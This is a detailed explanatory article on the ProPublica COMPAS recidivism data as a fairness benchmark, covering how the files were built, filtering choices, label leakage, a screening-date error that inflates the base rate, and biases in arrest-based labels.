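# The COMPAS recidivism dataset as a benchmark for fairness and worst-group accuracy

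## What the COMPAS data are and how they became a benchmark

The COMPAS dataset is a collection of public records about people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It gives each person's age, sex, race, criminal history and risk score from a commercial product called COMPAS, and shows whether they were later arrested again. ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation, assembled the records for *Machine Bias*, a 2016 story about racial bias in the scores, and put them online. Machine learning researchers soon adopted them as a benchmark for comparing methods that are meant to treat groups of people equally, or at least not to fail badly on any one group.

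"COMPAS" can mean the product or the data, which causes some confusion. Many experiments "on COMPAS" discard the product's score and train a new model to predict who will be arrested again.

### The COMPAS tool

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) was developed by Northpointe, a company now called Equivant. It is one of several hundred risk assessment instruments, which add up facts about a person, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with an outcome such as a new arrest or a missed court date. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile* dates COMPAS to 2004 and lists 137 items and an interview of about an hour. The items cover criminal history, the current charge, family, employment, friends, recreation and personality. Nobody can recompute a score from the dataset because the product is proprietary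 and ProPublica's files lack several of the risk factors it uses.

Judges, probation officers and parole officers across the United States use such scores when they decide on bail, release before trial, sentences and supervision. In most places the judge may ignore the score. Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to hold or release a defendant before trial. Pretrial staff filled in the questionnaire with the defendant after the arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that 69% of defendants did this on the day they entered jail or the day after. Each defendant received at least three scores, for the risk of recidivism (committing a new offence), of violence, and of failing to appear in court. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

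Equivant still sells COMPAS as part of its Northpointe Suite, according to its undated product page *Risk Needs Assessments*. It is less clear whether Broward still uses the tool. OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office, surveys the state's pretrial release programs every year. In its *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025), 22 of 33 programs reported using a risk tool in 2024. They reported ten different tools, of which OPPAGA names nine, and COMPAS is not among those nine. The previous year's report named all nine tools in use in 2023, again without COMPAS. Broward runs the largest program in the survey, with 9,400 defendants in 2024, but the reports do not say which tool it uses. Florida's pretrial programs, including Broward's, have probably dropped COMPAS, though there is a small chance that it is the unnamed tenth tool. The survey does not cover sentencing, prisons or probation.

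### How ProPublica built the files

Before 2016, outsiders had little evidence for judging criminal risk scores. A 2013 review of 19 risk instruments found that for most of them, only one or two American studies had tested the predictions, and the instrument's own developers had often written those studies. One of the reviewers told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of studies on racial bias in the scores. ProPublica chose Broward County because it is a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS for pretrial release decisions, and because Florida has strong open-records laws.

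ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the dataset was built. The Broward sheriff's office gave ProPublica the scores of all 18,610 people it had scored in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica dropped scores from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. It then downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, dated through the end of March 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Florida State University researchers had used the same matching method when they evaluated COMPAS for the sheriff in 2009 and 2010. Name matching sometimes produces errors, which a later section discusses. Jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the Florida Department of Corrections showed when each person was incarcerated.

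What the data can show depends on how ProPublica matched scores to criminal cases and how it defined recidivism. It matched a score to a case if the arrest or charge was dated within 30 days of the COMPAS assessment, and left people without such a case out of much of its analysis. ProPublica defined recidivism as a new offence that led to a jail booking and came after the crime for which the person was scored. It excluded traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing a court hearing, and later charges for older crimes. It used a two-year window because Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanor or felony within two years.

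ProPublica released the resulting database and several spreadsheet files together with its code. Most experiments start from compas-scores-two-years.csv, the two-year file, which has 7,214 people and 53 columns. ProPublica meant this file to include only people with two full years of follow-up, but the rule it applied also included others. This affects the share of people marked as rearrested, as the next sections explain.

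### One table and five rates

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. Here there are two: people with a recorded new arrest within two years, whose label is 1, and people without one, whose label is 0. COMPAS gives a score and not a class, so ProPublica had to choose a cutoff. It treated 1 to 4 as a prediction of no new arrest and 5 to 10 as a prediction of one, on the ground that Northpointe's guide describes medium and high scores as the ones that interest supervision agencies. Counting predictions against outcomes gives a confusion matrix:

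| | Score 1–4 (low) | Score 5–10 (medium or high) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest in two years | 2,681 | 1,282 | 3,963 |
| New arrest in two years | 1,216 | 2,035 | 3,251 |
| Total | 3,897 | 3,317 | 7,214 |

Nearly every number in the literature on COMPAS is a ratio of cells in a table like this one.

- The base rate is the share of people whose label is 1: 3,251 / 7,214 = 45.1%.
- Accuracy is the share of correct predictions: (2,681 + 2,035) / 7,214 = 65.4%.
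- The false positive rate is the share rated medium or high among people with no new arrest: 1,282 / 3,963 = 32.3%.
- The false negative rate is the share rated low among people who did have a new arrest: 1,216 / 3,251 = 37.4%.
- The positive predictive value is the share with a new arrest among people rated medium or high: 2,035 / 3,317 = 61.4%.

ProPublica wrote that the score correctly predicted recidivism 61 percent of the time. This figure is the positive predictive value, the share of people flagged as higher risk who were rearrested, but it is easy to mistake for accuracy. Positive predictive value also responds differently from the error rates to a change in the mix of people. If half of the 3,251 rearrested people were removed at random, the false positive rate would stay at 32.3%, because it is calculated only from people who were not rearrested, and the false negative rate would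 barely change. The positive predictive value would fall to about 44%, because all 1,282 false positives would remain while the number of true positives would fall by about half.

The tool's accuracy of 65.4% is about ten points higher than that of a rule that predicts "no new arrest" for everybody, which is right for 3,963 of the 7,214 people, or 54.9%. Most of the tool's weakness does not come from the cutoff, since ProPublica found a concordance of only 66.4% on the full 1-to-10 scale. Concordance is roughly the chance that, of two randomly chosen people, the one who reoffends had the higher score, and a coin toss would give 50%. Northpointe's own validation study had reported 68%, and the company cites 70% as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy.

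### Training a new model on the same people

When an experimenter sets the COMPAS score aside and trains a new model, the columns that the model may use are called its features. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the experimenter uses to divide people into groups and check whether the model treats them alike. It may also be a feature. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses a typical set-up with seven features: age, sex, the number of prior offences, three counts of juvenile offences, and whether the charge is a felony or a misdemeanor. Race is the protected attribute and is not a feature.

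The experimenter then splits the people into a training set and a test set. A flexible model can memorise the answers it was trained on, so the experimenter trains the model on the first set and measures its accuracy on the second. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* uses 3,166 people for training and another 2,112 for testing.

Learning means reducing a loss, a number that measures how bad one prediction is. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes is the log loss. If the model gives person *i* a probability *p* of a new arrest, the loss is −log *p* when the arrest happens and −log(1 − *p*) when it does not. A model that gives 80% to someone who is indeed rearrested incurs a loss of 0.22. If that person is not rearrested, the loss is 1.61, about seven times as much. Ordinary training picks the model parameters θ with the smallest average loss over the *n* people in the training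 data:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) trains a model *f* to minimize the average loss ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) over the training data, where *x* is a person's features and *y* is the label. It is the baseline that almost every method in the later sections is meant to beat. Because every person counts equally in the average, each group counts in proportion to its size. Men were 4,997 of the 6,172 people in ProPublica's main sample, or 81%, so a model can reach a low average loss while predicting poorly for women.

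Models trained with ERM are only slightly more accurate than the COMPAS tool itself. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, logistic regression, a very simple model, reached 67.05% accuracy. A small decision tree reached 67.00%, gradient boosting 66.48% and a random forest 66.34%. The data rows differ from those used for the table above, so the comparison with the tool's 65.4% is rough. The best and worst of the four models differ by 15 people out of 2,112, which leaves very little room to show on COMPAS that a more sophisticated method predicts better.

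### Why researchers took the data up

The COMPAS data became a benchmark in large part because they are easy to get and use. Anyone can download the files from GitHub, a public site for sharing code, without applying or paying. People use the data even though, as the *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* notes, ProPublica specified no licence and has not updated them since 2017. The two-year file has 7,214 rows, so a laptop can train a model on it in seconds. *Predicting Crime*, a case study for students of statistics, loads the file with a single line of code.

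Researchers usually obtain criminal justice data far more slowly. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how they may spend years building relationships with agencies, then sign agreements that restrict what they can use and share, then link records across outdated systems that staff fill in by hand. ProPublica instead obtained the scores through a public records request, downloaded the court and prison records from public websites, linked everything itself and made the resulting dataset freely available.

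The content of COMPAS also suited the field. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, attribute the basic merit of COMPAS and its two main rivals to three properties: the data come from real human processes, they record protected attributes, and the base rate differs between groups. The last property matters because several definitions of fairness can agree when two groups have the same base rate, leaving no trade-off between them to study. COMPAS was also well known. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants had received medium or high scores almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe defended its tool with other statistics, and the dispute led to theoretical work on which definitions of fairness can hold together. Researchers who used COMPAS could therefore point to a controversy their readers already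 knew. In 2019, Barenstein called it perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field.

Bao and colleagues offer an explanation for why researchers keep using COMPAS even though its faults are public. Machine learning rewards methods papers, which propose an algorithm and justify it by comparing it with earlier ones. The dataset serves only as a common basis for comparison. Once an influential paper has used COMPAS, later researchers must use it too if their results are to be comparable. After a few rounds, reviewers expect to see it, and authors who leave it out risk rejection. Conference deadlines add to the pressure. When reviewers ask for another experiment, authors may have less than a week to reply, so they use whatever dataset about people is free to download and includes demographic labels. Each author therefore has a reason to repeat even an experiment known to be flawed, and each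 repetition makes the benchmark look more established.

Bao and colleagues base this argument on their knowledge of how conferences work, not on a count of rejections. A survey by Fabris and colleagues fits their account. Of the 226 datasets it covers, more than 100 appear in a single article, while nine appear in ten or more. Convenience could produce the same skew, though. Better evidence comes from another benchmark, German Credit, which contains records of loan applicants from the 1970s. A 2019 report showed that its sex column is unreliable, because one code covers both single men and several categories of women. Researchers went on using it for years to test fairness between the sexes. Habit can explain that choice but convenience cannot, because the dataset lacks the usable protected attribute that such a test needs.

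### How often they use it

The same survey has the fullest count of how often each dataset appears in fairness research. Fabris and colleagues searched the main machine-learning and fairness conferences from 2014 to June 2021 and found 558 articles whose titles and contents concerned fairness. Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census used to predict income, appears in 118 of them. COMPAS is second with 81, about one in seven, and German Credit is third with 35.

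Later counts cover narrower parts of the literature, so they cannot show a trend, but COMPAS is prominent in them too. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reviewed 48 works on training models across many separate data holders, 12 of which used COMPAS. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found it in 30 software engineering studies, compared with 48 for Adult. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) examined the 2023 papers with "fair" in the title at two large conferences and found that eight of the ten most popular datasets were the same as before. The main addition, Folktables, was designed as a modern replacement for Adult, but Adult was still used more that year, with 13 uses to Folktables' 10.

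Papers from 2026 still use COMPAS as a benchmark. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) tests a model-auditing method on COMPAS, German Credit and a set of student records, which it describes as "well-known benchmark datasets". *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) uses COMPAS to study how much unfairness remains after a model satisfies several fairness criteria at once. It compares Black and white defendants and keeps 5,278 people, as *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* does. *FairSplit* (2026) divides people into four groups by sex and by whether they are over 25. The smallest group holds only 5% of the data.

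These papers sometimes use different tables under the name COMPAS. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which assembles a standard corpus of fairness datasets, lists three versions, with 11,757, 6,172 and 4,743 rows. None of them is the two-year file, which has 7,214 rows.

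## Choosing the file, the rows and the columns

All these row counts come from a single release. On its repository page, ProPublica's *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, the newsroom names a database, compas.db, as the main dataset and describes the rest only as other files "as needed for the analysis". Most researchers skip the database and load one of the spreadsheet files:

| File | Rows | One row is |
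|---|---|---|
| compas-scores-raw.csv | about 60,800 | one score, with three scores per assessment |
| compas-scores.csv | 11,757 | one person scored before trial |
| compas-scores-two-years.csv | 7,214 | one person, with the two-year label |
| compas-scores-two-years-violent.csv | 4,743 | one person, with a label for violent offences |
| cox-parsed.csv | 13,419 | one period of one person's follow-up |
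| cox-violent-parsed.csv | 18,316 | the same, for violent offences |

The Cox files are for survival analysis, which studies how long people go before an event. ProPublica did not count time a person spent in jail or prison, so one person can have several rows. D-Lab's *Bias in the algorithm* loads 13,419 rows from cox-parsed.csv, which cover only 10,331 people. Splitting these rows at random will put some people in both the training set and the test set.

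Barenstein found that ProPublica left people whose new offence was non-violent out of the violent file, when it should have kept them with a label of 0. After further filtering, the file has 4,020 people, of whom 652 committed a new violent offence. Predicting "no" for everybody is therefore right 83.8% of the time, so a model with 84% accuracy on this file is barely better than that baseline.

### From 11,757 people to 5,278

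ProPublica first dropped the 756 people with the highest ID numbers. Barenstein could find no reason for this. The IDs do not follow date order, and many of these people had enough follow-up to be included. ProPublica also dropped 719 people whose scores it could not match to a criminal case. Of these, 49 were among the 756, so 10,331 people remained after both cuts.

To get from there to 7,214, ProPublica kept people who had either a new arrest within two years or at least two years outside jail and prison. (The rule let in 998 people it should have excluded, which the next section takes up.) ProPublica calculated its error rates on these 7,214 people. Its regressions also needed details of the charge, so for those it filtered the file again. Responsibly's *Demo*, which reruns ProPublica's notebook in a Python fairness package, repeats most of the reasons:

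- The arrest must fall within 30 days of the COMPAS screening, before or after. With a longer gap, ProPublica assumed that it had attached the score to the wrong offence.
- The column is_recid must not be −1, ProPublica's code for a person with no matching case.
- The charge must not be an ordinary traffic offence (code "O"), because such offences do not lead to jail. There were only two.
- The score category must not be "N/A", since a person without a score is no use in a study of scores.

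This leaves 6,172 people. Most of the filtering code has no effect on the two-year file, because ProPublica had already removed everybody with a −1 or an "N/A". The 30-day rule accounts for at least 1,040 of the 1,042 people removed. It also removes anyone whose gap in days is blank, because a comparison with a missing value comes out false.

Many fairness papers then keep only the defendants whom the sheriff's office recorded as Black or white, which gives 5,278.

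Some papers use other totals. *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) uses 6,167 rows from a version that other researchers had preprocessed. The missing five are probably people with a blank charge description. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) reports following ProPublica's processing but has 6,128 rows, and it gives no reason for the missing 44.

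Deleting every row with a missing value, a common cleaning step, would remove everyone without a new arrest from the two-year file, because the columns about the new arrest are blank for them. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) counts 6,395 rows with at least one missing value, 88.6% of the file, so only 819 people would remain.

### Who is in the rows

| | Two-year file | After ProPublica's filters |
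|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,696 | 3,175 |
| White | 2,454 | 2,103 |
| Hispanic | 637 | 509 |
| Other | 377 | 343 |
| Asian | 32 | 31 |
| Native American | 18 | 11 |
| Men | 5,819 | 4,997 |
| Women | 1,395 | 1,175 |
| Total | 7,214 | 6,172 |

Crossing race with sex produces some very small groups. Responsibly's breakdown of the filtered file has 549 Black women and 482 white women, but only 82 Hispanic women, two Asian women and two Native American women. If 40% of the people go into the test set, it will contain about four Native Americans, men and women combined.

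The choice of rows alone changes the results. The base rate is 45.1% in the two-year file and 47.0% among the 5,278 filtered rows, so the accuracy of predicting "no new arrest" for everybody falls from 54.9% to 53.0%. Filtering also slightly narrows the COMPAS tool's accuracy gap between white and Black defendants, from 3.2 points to 2.3. ProPublica's tables for the two-year file give an accuracy of 67.0% for white defendants and 63.8% for Black defendants, while Responsibly gets 67.2% and 64.9% on the filtered rows. A new method that narrowed the gap by one point would therefore reduce it about as much as ProPublica's filters do unintentionally.

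### Which columns to use

A typical experiment uses seven to ten of the two-year file's 53 columns.

| Columns | Contents | Use as features |
|---|---|---|
| age, sex, race | demographics | yes, unless the design withholds a protected attribute |
| priors_count, juv_fel_count, juv_misd_count, juv_other_count | prior offences; juvenile felonies, misdemeanors and other offences | yes |
| c_charge_degree | felony or misdemeanor | yes |
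| c_charge_desc | the charge in words | with care |
| decile_score, score_text | the COMPAS score, as a number and as a category | only on purpose |
| compas_screening_date, c_jail_in, c_jail_out | dates of the screening and the jail stay | no |
| is_recid, columns beginning r_ or vr_, start, end, event | later arrests and length of follow-up | never |
| name, first, last, dob, case numbers | identity | never |

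Several columns repeat others. The age category follows from age, and the score category follows from the score. The file also contains both the prior count and the decile score twice under the same names. Duplicates do little harm to accuracy, but they make it harder to tell which feature a model relies on.

Including the charge description adds many columns to the data. Most models need numbers, so experimenters use one-hot encoding, which turns each distinct value into its own column of zeros and ones. In *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, the data had 403 columns with the charge description and 14 without it. Many of the extra 389 may apply to only a handful of people each, and a flexible model can use them to memorise individuals.

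### How leakage shows itself

Leakage occurs when a feature contains information about the outcome that nobody would have at the time of the prediction. The clearest example is is_recid, which records a new arrest at any time up to the end of ProPublica's data, while the two-year label records one within two years. Barenstein's cross-tabulation shows that the two columns agree for 6,994 of the 7,214 people, so a model that copies is_recid is 97% accurate. The details of the new arrest also leak the label. As *Fairness in Forecasting of Observations of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) describes, people with a label of 1 also have an entry for the degree of the new charge and the number of days until the arrest, so even a blank in those columns reveals the label.

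Ordinary models trained on these data reach 66% to 67% accuracy, as in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*. With 2,112 people in the test set, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way. If an experiment reports 80% or 95% accuracy on the two-year label, by far the most likely explanation is that an input column leaks the label, and the next most likely is that the experiment used a different label.

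The problem with the screening date is harder to notice. Everybody in the two-year file who was screened after 1 April 2014 has a label of 1. A rule that uses only the date, predicting a new arrest for those people and none for the rest, is right for 4,961 of 7,214 people, or 68.8%. Using the COMPAS tool's predictions for everybody screened earlier raises accuracy to 70.6%, five points better than the tool alone. Researchers are more likely to believe this result than the 97%, because the improvement looks modest.

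Jail dates can leak in the same way, because people usually enter jail within days of the screening. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) discarded names and redundant columns when selecting its ten features, but kept c_jail_in and a jail release time. If the entry date went into the model as a number, the model could learn the cutoff. The length of the jail stay is also a problem because it depends partly on the decision to release or hold the defendant, which comes after the score, so it would not be available to a tool meant to inform that decision. Responsibly finds a correlation of 0.21 between the length of stay and the score.

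### What the files lack, and what they should not contain

The files contain the COMPAS score but not the questionnaire answers used to calculate it. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job, and the questionnaire includes a question about how hard the person finds it to get work above the minimum wage. The two-year file has no column for any of this. A new model therefore uses different information from COMPAS, and a difference between their predictions does not show that either is wrong, because it may come from an answer available only to COMPAS.

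The release includes every defendant's full name and date of birth. ProPublica needed these to link the records, but experiments don't need them. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* confirms that the dataset identifies people directly. Copies have spread well beyond ProPublica's repository. For example, the data site Baselight hosts one taken from Kaggle, another data-sharing site, with the name and birth date columns intact. Experimenters should delete these columns and the case numbers as soon as they load the file, and should not post a processed version that still has them.

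### Several tasks under one name

Criminal Justice Datasheets lists two possible prediction targets, the new arrest and the COMPAS score, which are very different problems. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* uses 5,278 people, leaves out the score and predicts the two-year label. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use 60,789 rows of raw assessments and predict whether the score is 5 or higher. Their logistic regression is 86% accurate overall, 90% for defendants who are not Black and 81% for Black defendants.

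Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's 86% is not an improvement on the 67%, because their model predicts the output of a formula, which is easier than predicting an arrest. Each row in their dataset is a score, not a person, and the rows are split about equally between the risks of recidivism, violence and failure to appear. Probation cases, which ProPublica left out of its own analysis, make up 31% of the rows. The dataset also includes marital status and legal status, which the two-year file lacks, and a recommended supervision level. That level is probably derived from the score, so if the model used it as a feature, some of the 86% is due to leakage.

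A model can also use the COMPAS score as a feature and the new arrest as the target. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* does this with eight features, three of them versions of the score. The score existed before the outcome, so this is not leakage. But the new model then inherits whatever information the score carries from the questionnaire, along with any racial disparity in the scores, so its fairness results partly reflect Northpointe's tool.

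That paper, like Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, wrongly describes the records as the training data for COMPAS. ProPublica assembled them to test the tool when it was already in use, and Barenstein points out that the data Northpointe used to develop it are not public.

### What the software packages ship

Many experimenters never open ProPublica's files, because a fairness package loads the data for them. AIF360 (AI Fairness 360) is a widely used Python toolkit. Users of R, a language for statistics, can choose between the packages behind mlr3fairness' *COMPAS Dataset* and fairness' *Modified COMPAS dataset*. All three start from ProPublica's filters and then diverge:

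| | AIF360 | mlr3fairness | fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | ProPublica's filters | 6,172, or Black and white defendants only | 6,172 |
| COMPAS score | no | yes | no |
| Juvenile counts | yes | no | no |
| Protected attribute | sex and race | sex, or race in the smaller version | user's choice |
| Race groups | white, not white | six, or two in the smaller version | six |
| Column to watch | charge description | is_recid | another model's predictions |

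AIF360's default coding of race narrows the gap in base rates, because it compares white defendants with everyone else and so puts Hispanic and Asian defendants in the same group as Black defendants. The base rate is 48.8% in this combined group of 4,069 and 39.1% among white defendants, a gap of 9.7 points. Between Black and white defendants alone, the gap is 13.2 points. The toolkit also codes "no new arrest" as the favourable outcome and women as the privileged group, meaning the group expected to do better, so a user who assumes the opposite will get the signs of some fairness measures backwards.

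The R packages need more caution with columns. The mlr3fairness data includes is_recid alongside the two-year label, so training on every column except the label leaks the answer to the model. The package's documentation also states three of the filters backwards. For example, it says that people whose is_recid is not −1 were removed, which would leave nobody with a usable record, but the row count of 6,172 shows that the package contains the right people. The fairness package includes an earlier model's probabilities and yes-or-no predictions, which are useful for practising fairness measures but unsuitable as input to a new model. Only mlr3fairness comes with an explicit warning not to benchmark new fairness algorithms on the data.

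### What a paper has to state

Some evidence on how much these choices matter comes from another dataset, Bank, which records telemarketing calls. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* trained the same models on Bank under each of the ways nine articles had prepared it. Over ten train-test splits, the choice of preparation hardly changed how the models ranked by predictive performance but greatly changed how they ranked by fairness. The comparison probably understates the problem, because it varied only the dataset version and the protected attributes, not the other features. Preparing COMPAS involves at least as many choices as preparing Bank.

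For other people to compare their numbers with a COMPAS result, they need to know:

- the file or package, with its version, and the number of people left after each filter;
- whether the people screened after 1 April 2014 are still in;
- the target column, and its base rate in the training and test sets;
- every feature by name, including whether the model sees race, the COMPAS score or the charge description;
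- how the paper groups race, sex and age, what it does with the smaller racial groups, and how many people each group has in the test set;
- how it splits the data, with the random seed, and whether it calculates means for rescaling from the training set alone.

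## Checking the outcome label and the recorded attributes

Anyone who trains or tests a model on the two-year label should first remove the 998 people in the two-year file who were screened after 1 April 2014. ProPublica's criminal records end at the start of April 2016, so these people do not have two full years of records. ProPublica included people screened this late only if they had a new arrest.

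### The 998 extra people

Barenstein found the error by plotting the number of people in the file by screening week. The counts stop at 1 April 2014 for people without a new arrest but continue to the end of December for people with one, because ProPublica's selection rule set no latest screening date for people with an arrest. As a result, of the 10,331 people in the larger set, the file includes 3,471 of the 3,473 with any new arrest but only 3,743 of the 6,858 without one.

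This was probably unintentional. ProPublica wrote in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that its logistic regression included only people with two years of recidivism data. Northpointe used the same file in its critique and also missed the error.

| | Two-year file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| People with a label of 1 | 3,251 | 2,253 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
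| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 52% |
| Negative predictive value | 69% | 76% |
| Accuracy of the COMPAS tool | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of predicting "no new arrest" for everybody | 54.9% | 63.8% |

The negative predictive value is the share of people without a new arrest among those rated low.

The false positive rate is the same because both files contain the same 3,963 people without a new arrest. The false negative rate could have changed. It stays put because the 998 extra people had almost the same scores as the other people with a new arrest: 62% of them scored 5 or higher, compared with 63% of the rest. The positive predictive value depends on the base rate *b*:

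$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\text{FNR})\,b}{(1-\text{FNR})\,b + \text{FPR}\,(1-b)}$$

With the error rates fixed, lowering *b* from 0.451 to 0.362 lowers the positive predictive value from 0.61 to 0.52.

The correction barely changes overall accuracy, but it widens the gap between groups. In Barenstein's tables by race, accuracy rises from 67.0% to 68.9% for white defendants and falls from 63.8% to 62.4% for Black defendants, so the gap doubles from 3.2 points to 6.5. This happens because the correction removes people with new arrests. The tool is right more often about Black defendants who have a new arrest than about those who do not, and the reverse is true for white defendants. An experiment on worst-group accuracy can therefore produce quite different results on the corrected file even when average accuracy looks the same.

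The correction also removes most of the tool's apparent advantage over predicting "no new arrest" for everybody, which shrinks from 10.5 points to 2.1.

A new model trained on the two-year file will give probabilities that are too high. The extra people multiply the odds of a label of 1 by 3,251 / 2,253, or 1.44. If they resemble the other people with new arrests, someone with a 41% chance of a new arrest in the corrected file has a 50% chance in the two-year file. A model that predicts an arrest whenever the probability exceeds 50% will then flag some people who are more likely than not to avoid a new arrest.

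### The correction and what it leaves

In Python, with the file loaded as a pandas table called df, the correction takes one line:

```python
df = df[df["compas_screening_date"] <= "2014-04-01"]
```

This should leave 5,003 men and 1,213 women. ProPublica's later filters don't set a latest screening date, so the versions with 6,172 and 5,278 people need the same date filter. Anyone using a packaged copy without the screening date has to use ProPublica's file instead.

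Some unevenness remains near the cutoff. ProPublica required people without a new arrest to have spent two years outside jail and prison, and those screened in early 2014 could meet this requirement only if they spent almost no time inside. Barenstein estimates that among people without a new arrest, 88% of those screened in mid-January 2014 met it, but only 71% of those screened just before 1 April. He therefore considers a cutoff in early January better in principle, though a cutoff of 15 January only changes the base rate from 36.2% to 36.3%.

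The corrected file still lacks the 756 people whom ProPublica dropped for no known reason. It also includes some people whose new offence took place in custody, though Barenstein puts these at under 2% of people with a new arrest.

### Arrest and offence

The label records an arrest, but many papers treat it as a record of crime. The two differ when the police miss someone who reoffends or arrest someone who did nothing. The files also cover only charges in Broward County, as the *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* notes, so a person who reoffends in neighbouring Miami-Dade County can still have a label of 0.

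These errors matter more if they are more common in some groups than in others, and Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, give reasons to think they are. They cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black people for drug offences more than twice as often. For violent crime, they judged from limited evidence that differences in policing play no major part. However, Bao and colleagues cite later work, partly by the same researchers, which found that the chance of an arrest for a violent crime also varies with race.

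Researchers cannot count the missing offences from the COMPAS files, so Fogliato and colleagues use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how many there would have to be to overturn a given finding. They call someone who reoffends without an arrest a hidden recidivist. To simplify the algebra, they assume that there are no false arrests and that every Black defendant who reoffends has an arrest on record. α is then the share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists. It can also stand for how much more common hidden recidivists are among white defendants than among Black defendants.

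In the confusion matrix, a hidden recidivist moves from "no new arrest" to "new offence" but keeps the same score. Write *p*<sub>ij</sub> for the share of white defendants with label *i* and prediction *j*. Let α₀ be the share who are hidden recidivists with low scores and α₁ the share who are hidden recidivists with medium or high scores, so that α = α₀ + α₁. The error rates for offences are then:

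$$\text{FPR}^* = \frac{p_{01}-\alpha_1}{p_{00}+p_{01}-\alpha}, \qquad \text{FNR}^* = \frac{p_{10}+\alpha_0}{p_{10}+p_{11}+\alpha}$$

Putting all the hidden recidivists in one score column, and then all in the other, gives the lowest and highest possible values.

Fogliato and colleagues use this to test a common explanation of ProPublica's findings, that the racial gaps in error rates come only from different rates of reoffending. In the two-year file, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. If both groups really reoffended at the same rate, α would have to be 0.12. For the file's 2,454 white defendants, the formulas would give a false positive rate between 5% and 29% and a false negative rate between 37% and 60%. The rates for Black defendants are 45% and 28%, outside both ranges. Equal reoffending rates would therefore not make the error rates equal at this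 cutoff.

Under these assumptions, at least one of the two gaps that ProPublica reported must be at least as wide for offences as for arrests. Counting hidden recidivists, who reoffended but were not arrested, narrows the gap in false positive rates only if fewer than about 23% of them had medium or high scores. It narrows the gap in false negative rates only if more than about 52% did.

Findings in the tool's favour are also sensitive to hidden recidivism. A score is calibrated across races if people of different races with the same score have the same rate of new arrests. The COMPAS tool passes a chi-squared test of this (p = 0.49), but Fogliato and colleagues show that it would fail if there were 20 hidden recidivists, all of them white defendants with a score of 8. If at most about a tenth of the recidivists at any score can be hidden, 30 are needed. The concordance for white defendants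 is 0.69 when measured against arrests, but could be from 0.63 to 0.76 with α = 0.05 and from 0.51 to 0.84 with α = 0.12.

These ranges are worst cases. Real hidden recidivists are unlikely to share a single score, and any believable assumption about who they are would narrow the ranges. But *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduces the bounds with a general computational method, warns that unrealistic assumptions in such an analysis create a false sense of security.

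Hidden recidivists also affect accuracy. Correcting the label of one turns a correct prediction into an error or the reverse, so if they make up a share α of a group, correcting their labels can move the group's accuracy by at most α in either direction. In the corrected file, the 6.5-point accuracy gap between white and Black defendants would disappear if 6.5% of the white defendants were hidden recidivists with low scores. A comparison of two models on the same people is less sensitive to this problem, because only the hidden recidivists on whom the models disagree can affect it.

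### Custody and the length of follow-up

A person in jail has little opportunity for a new arrest, so the label also depends on who was free. Bao and colleagues call this a selective labels problem, because we can observe whether someone avoids a new arrest only if a court releases them. Broward used COMPAS in these decisions, so the people it held probably had higher scores than the people it released. Leaving out the detained people narrows the range of scores in the file and distorts estimates of how well the scores predict. If judges also detain Black defendants more readily than similar white defendants, the released members of the two groups are no longer comparable.

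ProPublica accounted for time in custody only for people with no new arrest, and the April 2014 cutoff does not correct this. For example, someone screened in July 2013 who then spent a year in prison would be left out if they had no new arrest, because they had less than two years of freedom before the records ended. The same person would be included with a label of 1 if they were arrested again by July 2015.

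The score may also help cause the outcome it is meant to predict. Barenstein cites research by Cowgill, partly on these data, which finds that judges sometimes follow the scores when setting bail and that longer detention affects recidivism.

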